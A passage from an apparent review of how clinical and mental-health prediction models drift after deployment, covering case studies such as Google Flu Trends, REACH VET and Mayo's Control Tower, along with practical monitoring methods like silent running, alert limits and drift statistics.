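The agents did better than models trained on students from the same datasets, but those models had only 290 and 93 training examples, and the test sets were also small. On the Dartmouth data, plain accuracy was 52% for the agents and 48% for the best trained model, a difference of about two students out of 40. For anxiety, the agents were barely ahead. Because the agents learn nothing from a cohort's labels, they cannot overfit to one year's students, but they depend on research findings that may stop being true and on a commercial model that its supplier can change.

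Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches in a system for cancer survivors, in which a language model could look up a person's phone data and compare it with that person's normal behaviour. On past records from 50 people, its balanced accuracy in predicting whether someone wanted help managing their emotions was 0.743 with that moment's diary entry and 0.651 without it. All the test cases came from prompts that people had answered, and nobody has yet tested the system when people do not answer, which is when it is meant to help.

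### Depression classifiers for social media text

A text classifier learns which words people with depression use more often than other people do, but the meaning of those words can change. A post about being "isolated" was probably about loneliness before 2020, but during the pandemic it could mean that the writer had tested positive for COVID-19.

In *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) used classifiers to estimate how depression changed during the pandemic. They found that a few words with unstable meanings could significantly alter the estimated trend, and that leaving out such words made the models generalise better. A public health agency that tracked the population with a fixed classifier could therefore mistake a change in vocabulary for a change in mental health.

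Labels also go out of date. Many datasets count someone as depressed because they once posted that they had been diagnosed. *Then and Now* (2022) looked at people who had disclosed a diagnosis more than five years earlier, and cautions that an old disclosure may no longer describe the person's condition. If a team retrained on recent posts but kept the old labels, the model would learn to associate depression with the writing of people who have since recovered.

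### Google Flu Trends

The models described so far are research prototypes, and no one's care depended on them. Google Flu Trends was a public service, launched in 2008, that estimated current flu activity from people's web searches. Its developers compared 50 million common search queries with official US figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 queries that tracked them best. The official figures took a week or two to appear, so a good estimate from searches would have given health services an earlier warning.

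Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, it predicted more than twice the actual share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Official figures that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu than the model did.

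Lazer and colleagues give two main explanations for the errors in Google's flu estimates. First, with so many queries and only 1,152 data points to match, some queries would fit by coincidence, including ones that were merely popular in winter. Second, Google was changing its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. News coverage of a bad season could do the same, and Google itself attributed the 2012–13 error to such coverage.

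Google's own product changed the behaviour its model was measuring. The company stopped publishing current estimates in 2015. Outsiders could document the failure because officials published independent figures every week. Developers of distress detectors rarely have such figures.

### REACH VET and its revision

Suicide-risk models in health care use medical records more than daily behaviour, but they also have to predict a rare and changeable human act. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has run REACH VET, a suicide prevention programme, nationally since 2017. Each month a model estimates every patient's risk of suicide in the next 30 days and lists the 0.1% at highest risk at each facility, about 6,000 people in all. Clinicians then review these veterans' care and contact them.

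The VA first developed the approach on records from 2009 to 2011, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy, a VA official. The deployed version is a logistic regression with 61 inputs, including diagnoses, past suicide attempts and emergency visits. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET model*, note that its weights date from 2017. They applied it to five months of 2018, when an average of 179 patients a month died by suicide. On average, 3.4 of them were among the 6,276 people on the model's list, so it missed 98.1% of the deaths.

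The model had already missed 97.8% of suicides in development, so that figure is not evidence of drift. A list of one patient in a thousand cannot contain most suicides unless prediction is nearly perfect. A better sign of drift would be a fall in how strongly risk is concentrated on the list. In development, the suicide rate among patients on the list was 30 times the overall rate. In 2018 it was 19.3 times the rate among other patients, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 12 to 31, so the apparent fall could be chance.

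The list is more useful for finding people at risk of attempting suicide than people at risk of dying by it. Within 30 days, about 5.2% of those on the list had attempted or died by suicide, while 0.05% had died by suicide. The VA's evaluation linked the programme to more completed appointments, more safety plans and fewer recorded attempts, but found no effect on deaths. McCarthy reports that a follow-up analysis found none either.

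McCarthy also reports that the share of listed veterans whom staff tried to contact rose from 43% in March 2017 to 99% in September 2021. These figures measure how often staff act on the list, but not whether the right people are on it.

The VA kept the 2017 weights until June 2025, when it introduced REACH VET 2.0 after public criticism. In March 2024 the charity Disabled American Veterans warned that the model used male veterans as its baseline and left out military sexual trauma (Government Executive, *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024). The new version includes sexual trauma and violence by a partner. Monitoring only for change would not have found these gaps, because they had been there since launch.

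Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new model uses 650 predictors and data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. It also reports better detection and equitable performance across demographic groups, but gives no figures. The newest records were over five years old when the model went into use, and all predate the pandemic, which changed how veterans use health care. The model therefore needs checking on current patients from the start.

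Retraining may also do little to improve prediction of the rarest outcome, death by suicide. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* describes refitting the original model for veterans involved with the courts or prisons, who have a high suicide rate. Positive predictive value for suicide attempts and deaths combined rose by 0.7 percentage points, which would add about five patients a month to the programme. The refitted model did not identify any more of the deaths.

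### Distress detection in schools, apps and chat assistants

Commercial systems already monitor far more people for signs of distress than the research prototypes do, and much less is known about their accuracy. In US schools, products such as Gaggle and GoGuardian Beacon scan what pupils write or search for on school accounts and devices, and alert staff to possible self-harm. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, reviewed such products in 2023 and found little evidence on how accurate they were.

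The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be no real concern. At best, about one alert in three was useful. These figures cover only one district and one period, and they do not measure how many pupils in distress the software missed.

Social media companies have mostly published counts. Facebook began using software to find posts about suicide in 2017, and a year later it said it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people. That number could rise because the detector improved, because more people were in danger or because the company lowered its threshold for flagging posts.

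In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. On a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model gave the desired response 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Because this compares two versions on a fixed test, it does not show whether detection stays accurate as users and their language change. The company had also acknowledged that safeguards could become less reliable during long conversations, so a model can get worse within a single chat even if nobody has altered it.

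None of these operators' figures cover both the false alarms and the missed cases of a single detector over several years. Companies often sell such tools as wellness or safety products, which usually face lighter rules than medical devices. The companies seldom learn what happened to people their software did not flag. A school district could still do a useful check by having counsellors record the result of every alert and review a random sample of unflagged accounts, though that review would mean reading the private writing of pupils who had given no cause for concern.

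## Setting up monitoring before a model goes live

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by reviewing stored records, often years later. To notice a failure as it happens, a hospital has to prepare before launch. Once staff act on a model's alerts, they change what happens to patients, and the hospital can no longer record how the model performs when nobody intervenes. The law requires some organisations to monitor their models, but most of the practical detail comes from voluntary guidance and from teams that have monitored models themselves.

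### Listing the models and choosing what to measure

The monitoring plan starts with an inventory of models. CHCANYS, the association of New York's community health centres, puts this first in its advice on writing an AI policy. A useful entry lists the model's version, developer and inputs, the patients it covers, the decision it informs and the person in charge of it. A laboratory manager who plans to replace a test code can then look up which models use it.

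A model's performance can appear to worsen sharply when only its patients have changed. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed VSAIL, a live model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates a patient's risk of thinking about or attempting suicide in the next 30 days. In its first year, the median number needed to screen was 19, meaning that staff had to assess 19 flagged patients to find one who had such thoughts or made an attempt. The number jumped in February 2021, after the hospital had begun running the model on a much broader group of patients, and the median from then on was 136. Among the original group, it was still only 22.

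The VSAIL team chose the number needed to screen, which is 1 divided by the positive predictive value (PPV), because it shows a clinic how much work the model will create. Vanderbilt's other model, LACE+, predicts readmission to help judge the quality of care, so Davis and colleagues tracked the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E). A falling ratio could mean that the hospital was preventing readmissions or that the predictions had become too high. Models that guide treatment need local calibration, but Davis and colleagues therefore recommend that models used to compare hospitals be maintained at a regional or national level, so that a local deviation can indicate a difference in local care.

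The same reasoning gives different measures for other decisions:

| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A nurse responds to an alert | Sensitivity, PPV and alerts per shift at the threshold in use |
| Staff contact a fixed number of people from a ranked list | Share of listed people who have the outcome, and share of all outcomes on the list |
| A surgeon and patient discuss an operation | Calibration near the risk at which the advice would change |
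| A hospital compares its results with those of others | O:E, from a model that every hospital uses unchanged |

### Recording a baseline during silent running

*Silent running* means running a model on live data without showing its output to the people who would act on it. This gives a baseline from the live data, which can differ from the research data, as it did for the Michigan infection model described earlier. The baseline should include the chosen accuracy measures, the number of scores and alerts per day, the spread of scores and the share of missing inputs. It should also include results for each patient group whose treatment the hospital wants to compare.

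*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at six Canadian sites that requires models to run silently before clinicians can see their results. An audit of the models waiting on the platform found missing files and one model whose label named the wrong type of scan. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 runs of three heart-imaging models failed in about six weeks of 2026, all because the imaging study contained no images of the required type. If a team knows this failure rate before a model goes live, it can recognise an abnormal rate later.

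Silent running has to last long enough to collect the outcomes needed for a baseline. If a model catches 80 of 100 sepsis cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 72% to 88%. If it catches 20 of 25, the interval is about 64% to 96%, which is too wide to help detect anything but a very large drop in performance.

### Setting limits and checking intervals

A limit is the value of a measure at which someone must act, and it should depend on how much harm each kind of error causes. The decision threshold already implies a judgement about these harms, since choosing the 10% threshold discussed earlier means judging one missed case to be as harmful as nine false alerts.

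In the earlier sepsis example, 1,000 of 10,000 patients had sepsis. If sensitivity falls by one percentage point, the model misses 10 more cases. If specificity falls by one point, it raises 90 more false alerts. Missing 10 cases is as bad as raising 90 false alerts, so the hospital can set the same limit for a fall in either measure.

At the German hospital described earlier, one missed case counts as much as about 36 false alerts. With the same 10,000 patients, a one-point fall in sensitivity is then as bad as 360 false alerts. That is four times as bad as a one-point fall in specificity, so the limit on sensitivity should be four times as tight. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients had sepsis, specificity would matter more, because a one-point fall in specificity would add 99 false alerts, while a one-point fall in sensitivity would be as bad as 36.

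This arithmetic treats every false alert as equally harmful, but staff who receive too many may begin to ignore the true ones, so it is sensible to cap alerts per shift separately. Having two limits for each measure also helps. Crossing the first starts an investigation, and crossing the second stops the model, because at that point patients would be safer with the hospital's ordinary checks. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends explicit "go/no-go thresholds". A team that sets them before launch will find it harder to explain away a bad result later.

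The checking interval depends on how much harm can build up between checks. Suppose the example hospital sees its 10,000 patients in a year, and a broken data feed stops all alerts from a sepsis model that had been correctly flagging 800 patients a year, or about two a day. A monthly check would find the fault after 15 days on average, by which time about 33 patients with sepsis would have gone without an alert. A daily check would reduce that to about one. A slow change in a score that clinics use to plan routine appointments can wait for a monthly or quarterly check.

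One model can also need several monitoring intervals. Software can count scores and missing inputs daily or even hourly. Sensitivity cannot be calculated until the outcomes are known, and a weekly figure from five cases would mostly reflect chance.

### Who can switch a model off and on

Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, advises hospitals to decide who has authority over a tool before introducing it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides this authority into three decisions: whether to override the tool immediately, whether to suspend it across a unit, and whether it is safe to use again.

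Different people will usually decide whether to disregard an alert, suspend the model or restart it. The clinician at the bedside can disregard a single alert. Whoever can suspend the model needs to be reachable at night and able to act without waiting for a committee. Restarting can take longer, and the person who approves it should see evidence that the repair worked. On the Canadian platform, a model that breaches a limit goes back to silent running for new tests. If these do not resolve the problem, the hospital returns to an earlier version. Staff also need instructions for working without the model, since suspending a sepsis alert leaves patients unprotected if nurses have stopped doing their previous checks.

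Davis and colleagues note that the licence for a purchased model may forbid the hospital to recalibrate or retrain it, so switching it off may be the only remedy. The hospital should therefore negotiate the contract before purchase. The contract can give it the right to suspend the model, notice of new versions and access to the model's stored scores. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes sample contract language and a matrix for recording who does each task, who answers for it and whom they must consult or inform.

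### Daily monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024), Faust and colleagues describe the daily work of monitoring in unusual detail. Their model, Control Tower, predicts which inpatients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, need palliative care. It uses 126 inputs and produces about 80,000 scores a day.

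Four analysts took turns monitoring the model, a month at a time. The person who built the model was not one of them, because they were responsible for retraining it if necessary. The analyst on duty opened the monitoring page every Monday and Thursday. The Monday check caught faults from the weekend, and the Thursday check left time for repairs before the next weekend. If nothing was wrong, a check took five to ten minutes.

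The first screen compared the last two weeks of risk scores with the scores on the training data. Other screens showed changes in each input, missing values and the number of scores per day. The page listed each input's importance to the model, so the analyst could deal first with changes likely to affect predictions. If a change looked worrying, the analyst emailed the team. They decided together whether to act, because one analyst might dismiss a 5% shift that another would treat as urgent.

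The team used four colours for messages to clinicians. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a small change in layout. Yellow meant that performance might be worse, for instance because the scores were a day old, and that clinicians should use their discretion. Red meant that the tool had a problem, such as a completely missing input, and that clinicians should stop using it until the team had fixed it.

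The team published a sample of 14 errors from August 2019 to May 2023, drawn from emails with IT staff. Nearly all were failures or slowdowns of databases, servers and software connections. The clearest case of drift was an apparent gradual fall in troponin tests, which detect heart damage. The laboratory had adopted a new code for the tests that the model did not recognise, and the team fixed the problem by adding the code. Retraining would have taught the model to work around missing results that were in fact available.

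The account also shows how competing work and staff shortages can weaken monitoring. The team had planned to record which patients received palliative care, but this needed a separate data feed, and other work took priority. They could therefore see changes in the scores and inputs but could not measure whether the predictions were still accurate. During the pandemic, when the hospital put IT staff on leave, repairs that normally took a day took up to a week.

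Over two years, the average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day. The team considered this trend statistically significant but small in practice. But if the figure is in percentage points, it adds up to more than 3.5 points, which could matter for a model that predicts a risk close to zero for most patients. Without outcome data, the team could not tell whether patients had become sicker or the model had begun to overpredict.

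### What professional bodies recommend

The Joint Commission, which sets standards for US hospitals and accredits them, published guidance in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-founded nonprofit. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, they want hospitals to match monitoring to the risk and the setting and to identify who is responsible for the monitoring. A hospital can build its own system or contract the work out, for instance to the company that supplies its records software.

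Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, notes that the guidance counts a decline in model performance as a patient safety event. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, lists a related step, which is to add AI incidents to existing safety reporting systems. Staff could then report a failing sepsis model the same way they report a medication error.

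In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI, and Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first award to a health network. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the certification covers the organisation's processes and does not validate individual products, so a certified hospital can still be using an inaccurate model.

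The American College of Radiology (ACR) gives more specific guidance, but only for medical imaging. In its 2026 guidance, summarised in ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, the college tells practices to list every tool with its version, test it locally before use, monitor it for drift and define "stop rules". The college is also starting an accreditation programme for imaging facilities, with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026).

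Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, group maintenance by when it happens. *Preventive* work happens during development and includes choosing inputs whose relation to the outcome is likely to stay stable. *Preemptive* work prepares for known changes, such as a software upgrade or a new guideline. *Responsive* work begins when monitoring data show a decline, and *reactive* work begins when a user complains.

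Mayo's analysts found the troponin fault in the data, which was a responsive approach. A preemptive team would have heard about the new laboratory code and added it before the switch. A purely reactive hospital would have waited for a clinician to notice that some scores looked wrong, which is hard to do from a single patient.

Davis, Embí and Matheny recommend all four approaches but treat user complaints as the last resort, because patients may be harmed before anyone complains and clinicians may lose trust in the model. User feedback is also incomplete. In Montreal, clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports that the models returned, and Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians reviewed flagged and disputed cases more often than others. The 78% of ratings that were positive therefore cannot be used to estimate the models' accuracy.

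### How much of this advice rests on evidence

The Joint Commission's AI certification, CHAI's playbooks, the ACR's guidance and the four-part framework are all based on consensus or expert opinion. The Joint Commission (2025) describes itself as "evidence-based", but its AI certification followed meetings with more than 20 coalitions and groups. CHAI wrote its playbooks, which give step-by-step advice on managing AI, in workshops and working groups with more than 150 health AI leaders, according to CHAI (2026). The ACR's council approved its guidance at the college's annual meeting. Three researchers proposed the four-part framework and presented no new data.

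Research on monitoring methods is limited. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, searched for publications up to November 2023 and found 39 that described a specific method. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported testing or using the method in a clinic. Most relied on familiar measures such as the AUC and sensitivity, with little justification.

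Some recommendations nevertheless have good indirect support. Measured differences between hospitals support local testing. For example, the Epic sepsis model needed different thresholds at different hospitals to catch the same share of cases. Follow-up studies support checking calibration as well as ranking, and the mammography upgrade that tripled recall rates supports tracking software changes. The evidence is much weaker for any particular committee structure, checking interval or form of certification. These may be sensible, but the studies above show only that models go wrong and do not compare ways of organising the response.

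### How many hospitals check their models

Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy with their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with more money and those in a larger health system were more likely to have done these evaluations.

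The US government's health IT office reported higher figures from the 2024 survey. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after launch. Differences in how the two reports counted evaluations may explain part of the rise. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not show how good the checks were or whether a poor result led anyone to change or stop using a model.

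### Whether small hospitals can afford it

Routine checks take little staff time once the tools exist. Two Mayo sessions a week take 9 to 17 hours a year for one model, so 50 such models would take up to about 870 hours, less than half of one full-time post. That figure excludes repairs and the six months spent building the monitoring platform. Measuring accuracy and fairness takes longer. Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that an audit of two models at Stanford took 115 hours of staff time. The Canadian imaging platform is free to download, but each site needs its own network connections and expensive graphics processors.

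Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely, and more money would not solve this. If a hospital treats 20 patients with sepsis a year and its model detects 16, the confidence interval for sensitivity is about 18 percentage points either side of 80%, so a serious decline could go unnoticed for years.

One option is to pool data across sites, as the American College of Radiology (ACR) does in its Assess-AI registry, which collects the results of imaging tools. A language model extracts the finding, such as whether there was bleeding in the brain, from each radiologist's de-identified report. The registry checks this against the tool's result and shows each site how its figures compare with those of other sites using AI for the same purpose. Staff can then examine the disagreements locally. The ACR calls this cost-effective, though it runs the service and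 so has an interest in the claim.

The registry measures agreement with radiologists, who can be wrong and may have seen the tool's result before writing the report. It also needs a written report for every scan, and most sepsis or readmission predictions have no similar second opinion. For these, Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could monitor models together through the networks that already exchange patient records. A pooled average could still hide a broken data feed at one hospital, so each site would have to monitor its own inputs.

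Developers could do more of the monitoring, since they can compare results across many customers and spread the cost. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) propose that developers track drift and system stability while the organisations using the tools check that they are safe in the clinical workflow. Most of these researchers work for Google, and their subject is generative AI, but the same division could suit a risk score bought from a developer. But a developer may be slow to report a decline in its own product, so a hospital would need a contractual right to the results and at least a few checks of its own.

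Automation can reduce the remaining labour. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also use one AI model to grade another's written answers, after testing the grader against human experts. For a risk score, a simple program that emails staff when the number of scores or missing inputs passes a limit would handle much of the daily monitoring. The Mayo team planned such emails so that analysts could check the page less often, though they would still check it. Someone still has to find out whether an alarm reflects a new laboratory code, a change in patients or a failing model.

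*Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) quotes Joint Commission leaders as saying that they designed the certification to work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* makes a similar case for the playbooks. However, flexible standards do not give small organisations the money to hire staff. A small hospital can reasonably begin with an inventory, automatic daily counts, a contract that requires the developer to share its monitoring results, and a named person on each shift who can switch the model off. If it cannot manage even these for a model whose failure could kill patients, it should not use that model.

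## Checking inputs and predictions before outcomes are known

The *outcome delay* is the time between a prediction and when its outcome is known. For a sepsis alert it may be a day or two, but for a model that predicts hospital admission within a year it is a full year. A hospital that waited for outcomes before checking such a model could leave a broken data feed in place for months, but staff can examine the model's inputs and predictions straight away.

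George, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, call these early measures *leading indicators* and measures that need outcomes, such as the AUC, *lagging indicators*. Their model predicted which cancer patients would visit an emergency department within 30 days. During 77 days of silent running at a US cancer centre, the number of predictions dropped sharply for two weeks, the average predicted risk fell, and an index of drift in the inputs jumped. The feed from the hospital's records had partly failed, so the model was scoring patients on incomplete data. The software turned missing values into zeros, so it produced scores instead of error messages. The AUC for those weeks was not available until a month later, and the team thinks that monitoring performance alone would probably have missed the fault.

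### What staff can check at once

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, lists wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data among the faults that lead to wrong predictions in live systems. Missing values are the easiest of these to count, and the count should be separate for each input. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* describes a Danish leukaemia model with 84 inputs, several of which were missing unexpectedly often once the model was connected to live records. If one of the 84 inputs disappears completely, the overall share of missing values rises by only 1.2 percentage points, even if that input is the most important.

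A value can also be present but too old to be useful. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) analysed the stored predictions of a model that warns of circulatory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. As in the earlier lactate example, the model had apparently learned to treat a recent test as a warning sign. Counting missing values would not reveal this, because each record still contained a result, so staff also need to track the age of each measurement.

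Checks on units and codes test whether each value is in the form the model was built to use. For example, a normal blood glucose of 99 mg/dL is about 5.5 mmol/L. If a laboratory switched from mg/dL to mmol/L without notice, a model built for mg/dL would process a normal result as a fatally low one. A simple range check would catch this. An alarm for unrecognised codes would have caught the troponin fault at the Mayo Clinic.

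Staff can monitor a model's predictions by tracking the distribution of predicted risks and the alert rate. The average risk alone is not enough, because it can stay the same while more patients receive very high and very low scores. The daily number of alerts measures the workload, but the share of patients with an alert is better for detecting a change in the patients or the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares alerts and patient numbers three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

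The timing of alerts can matter too. In Bern, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, and the team stopped sending those alarms to doctors.

### The population stability index

The *population stability index* (PSI) measures how much the distribution of an input or of the predicted risk has changed. Staff divide the values into bands and compare each band's share of patients in the old data (e) with its share in the new data (a). The index is the sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e), where ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share rises or falls, because the two factors then have the same sign.

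| Age band | Old share (e) | New share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × −0.223 = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Oldest | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × 0.405 = 0.041 |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 needs no action. This one is about 0.06, even though the oldest band has grown by half. Suppose the model raises an alert for 2% of the youngest patients, 5% of the middle band and 20% of the oldest. The overall alert rate rises from 6.5% to 8.3%, so nurses have over a quarter more alerts to answer. The index would not pass 0.1 until the oldest band reached about 33% of patients, with the youngest shrinking to match.

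The customary limits come from banking. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to Lewis, who wrote about credit scoring in 1994 and named the index. Lewis suggested that a lender could leave its scoring model alone below 0.10, should investigate between 0.10 and 0.25, and might have to rebuild the model above 0.25. These limits are not tied to a defined size of shift or to sample size. They also vary between users, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2.

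Ignoring the sample size causes false alarms in small hospitals. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of new patients approximately follows a chi-square distribution, whose average is the number of bands minus one. With ten bands and 50 patients, the index averages about 9/50, or 0.18, by chance alone. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 24% of such samples exceeded the limit of 0.25 although the population was the same. In samples of 500 with a real shift, where the true index was 0.1, the result almost never reached 0.25. A limit of 0.25 should not flag a true value of 0.1, although the researchers present this as a missed shift. However, nobody has shown that a shift of that size is safe to ignore.

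The same mathematics gives a limit for the index that depends on the number of patients. With three bands, the index multiplied by the number of patients exceeds 6.0 by chance in about 5% of samples. In the age example, this product is 63 with 1,000 new patients, so the shift is almost certainly real. With 50 patients it is about 3, which could easily be chance. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any band's share has moved by more than a tolerance that users set in advance, such as five percentage points. A hospital could base that tolerance on the number of extra alerts it can handle.

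The index also fails if a band or category is empty in one period but not the other, because its value becomes infinite (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023). A new laboratory code would have this effect, so staff should list new and vanished categories separately.

### Comparing whole distributions

Bands hide any change within them. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* avoids this by using the unbanded values. For every possible value, software compares the share of earlier patients at or below it with the share of recent patients, and the test statistic is the largest gap. In the age example, 80% of earlier patients but only 70% of recent ones are younger than the oldest band, so the largest gap is at least 10 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, a 10-point gap counts as a shift once each period has about 370 patients.

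This test checks one input at a time. With 100 inputs, about five would raise a false alarm at every check, a repeated-testing problem that the next section covers. Single-input tests also miss changes in how inputs combine. If fever and a fast pulse used to occur in the same patients but now occur in different ones, each may be as common as before, and neither input's test would detect the change.

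The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole patient records from two periods. A formula called a kernel gives any two patients a similarity score. If the population has not changed, patients from different periods are, on average, as similar as patients from the same period. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the old data, plus the average within the new data, minus twice the average between the two. It is close to zero when the populations match and grows as they diverge. To test whether a value could be due to chance, software shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates it each time. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend MMD for data with many inputs but note that it needs a suitable kernel.

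Another way to check for changes in the inputs is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, then test it on records it has not seen. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy clearly above 50% means the data have changed. Staff can then examine the inputs that contribute most to the classifier's decisions.

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared how well a classifier, a kernel test and a set of Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detected shifts in a dataset of 130,486 photographs of the retina. The team created the shifts by changing the mix of images. With 500 training images and 500 test images from each population, the classifier detected every shift towards poorer image quality or towards patients with other illnesses. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a shift in patients' sex,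 which people cannot see in these photographs, in 79% of trials. The other two methods did not detect that shift reliably.

Such shifts can matter even if no single image looks unusual. The diagnostic model in this study detected between 50% and 79% of cases of diabetic eye disease that needed referral, depending on the patient's ethnic group. If a clinic began to see more patients from a group in which the model detects fewer of these cases, the model would miss more disease.

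### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, simulated deploying a model on the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Toronto area from 2010 to 2020. The model used 91 inputs to estimate once a day whether a patient on a general medical ward would die in hospital within two weeks.

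The team first tried several detection methods on artificial shifts. The best one fed the old and new records into a model trained on the old data and used MMD to compare the two sets of outputs. This method needs no outcomes, and it responds mainly to changes that affect predictions. To monitor over time, the team applied it to a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

The detector found a shift when a model moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the other direction. It also found shifts for younger patients and for those who came from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals, but none between men and women. It found no shift when two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test. It did find shifts at another hospital where doctors began to order fewer BNP tests, which help diagnose heart failure, and fewer D-dimer tests, which help rule out blood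 clots. These changes came with a fall in AUC of 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. A hospital that logged only new equipment would have missed these changes in test ordering.

The pandemic period as a whole showed no shift, but the 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown. A comparison over too long a period can therefore dilute a brief change so much that it goes undetected.

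Subasri and colleagues then updated the model whenever they detected a shift. During the pandemic, this worked better than updating at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. The size of the gain is doubtful. They report an increase in AUC of 0.44, which would put the unchanged model at 0.56 at most, little better than chance, but elsewhere they report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the model in five diagnostic groups. They also appear to have chosen the update settings on the same 18 months of data they used to measure the gain, which tends to make results look better than they would be in later use.

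Updating a model still requires outcomes, even if the shift was detected without them. The team used the previous 60 days of data for each update, partly to allow for delays in recording deaths. A model that predicts an event a year ahead would have no complete recent outcomes to retrain on when a shift was detected.

### Chest X-rays and a new blood-test kit

Some of the same researchers had earlier tested these methods on medical images. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. Their model was built to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia. When COVID-19 arrived, the model's average AUC barely changed, but a detector that combined image features with the model's outputs picked up the shift in the data after a delay.

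In a second experiment, the team gradually added men to the new sample. With 4,000 images in each sample, the detector found the shift once extra men made up 40% of the new sample. With 500 images in each, it missed the shift at every level tested, up to 50%. Samples of 500 had been enough to detect the arrival of COVID-19, so the number of images needed depends on how much a change alters the images. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

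The detector's sensitivity also varied by age group. It detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an addition of patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Before launch, a hospital could use the same method, adding known numbers of each patient group to a test sample, to learn which changes its detector would miss.

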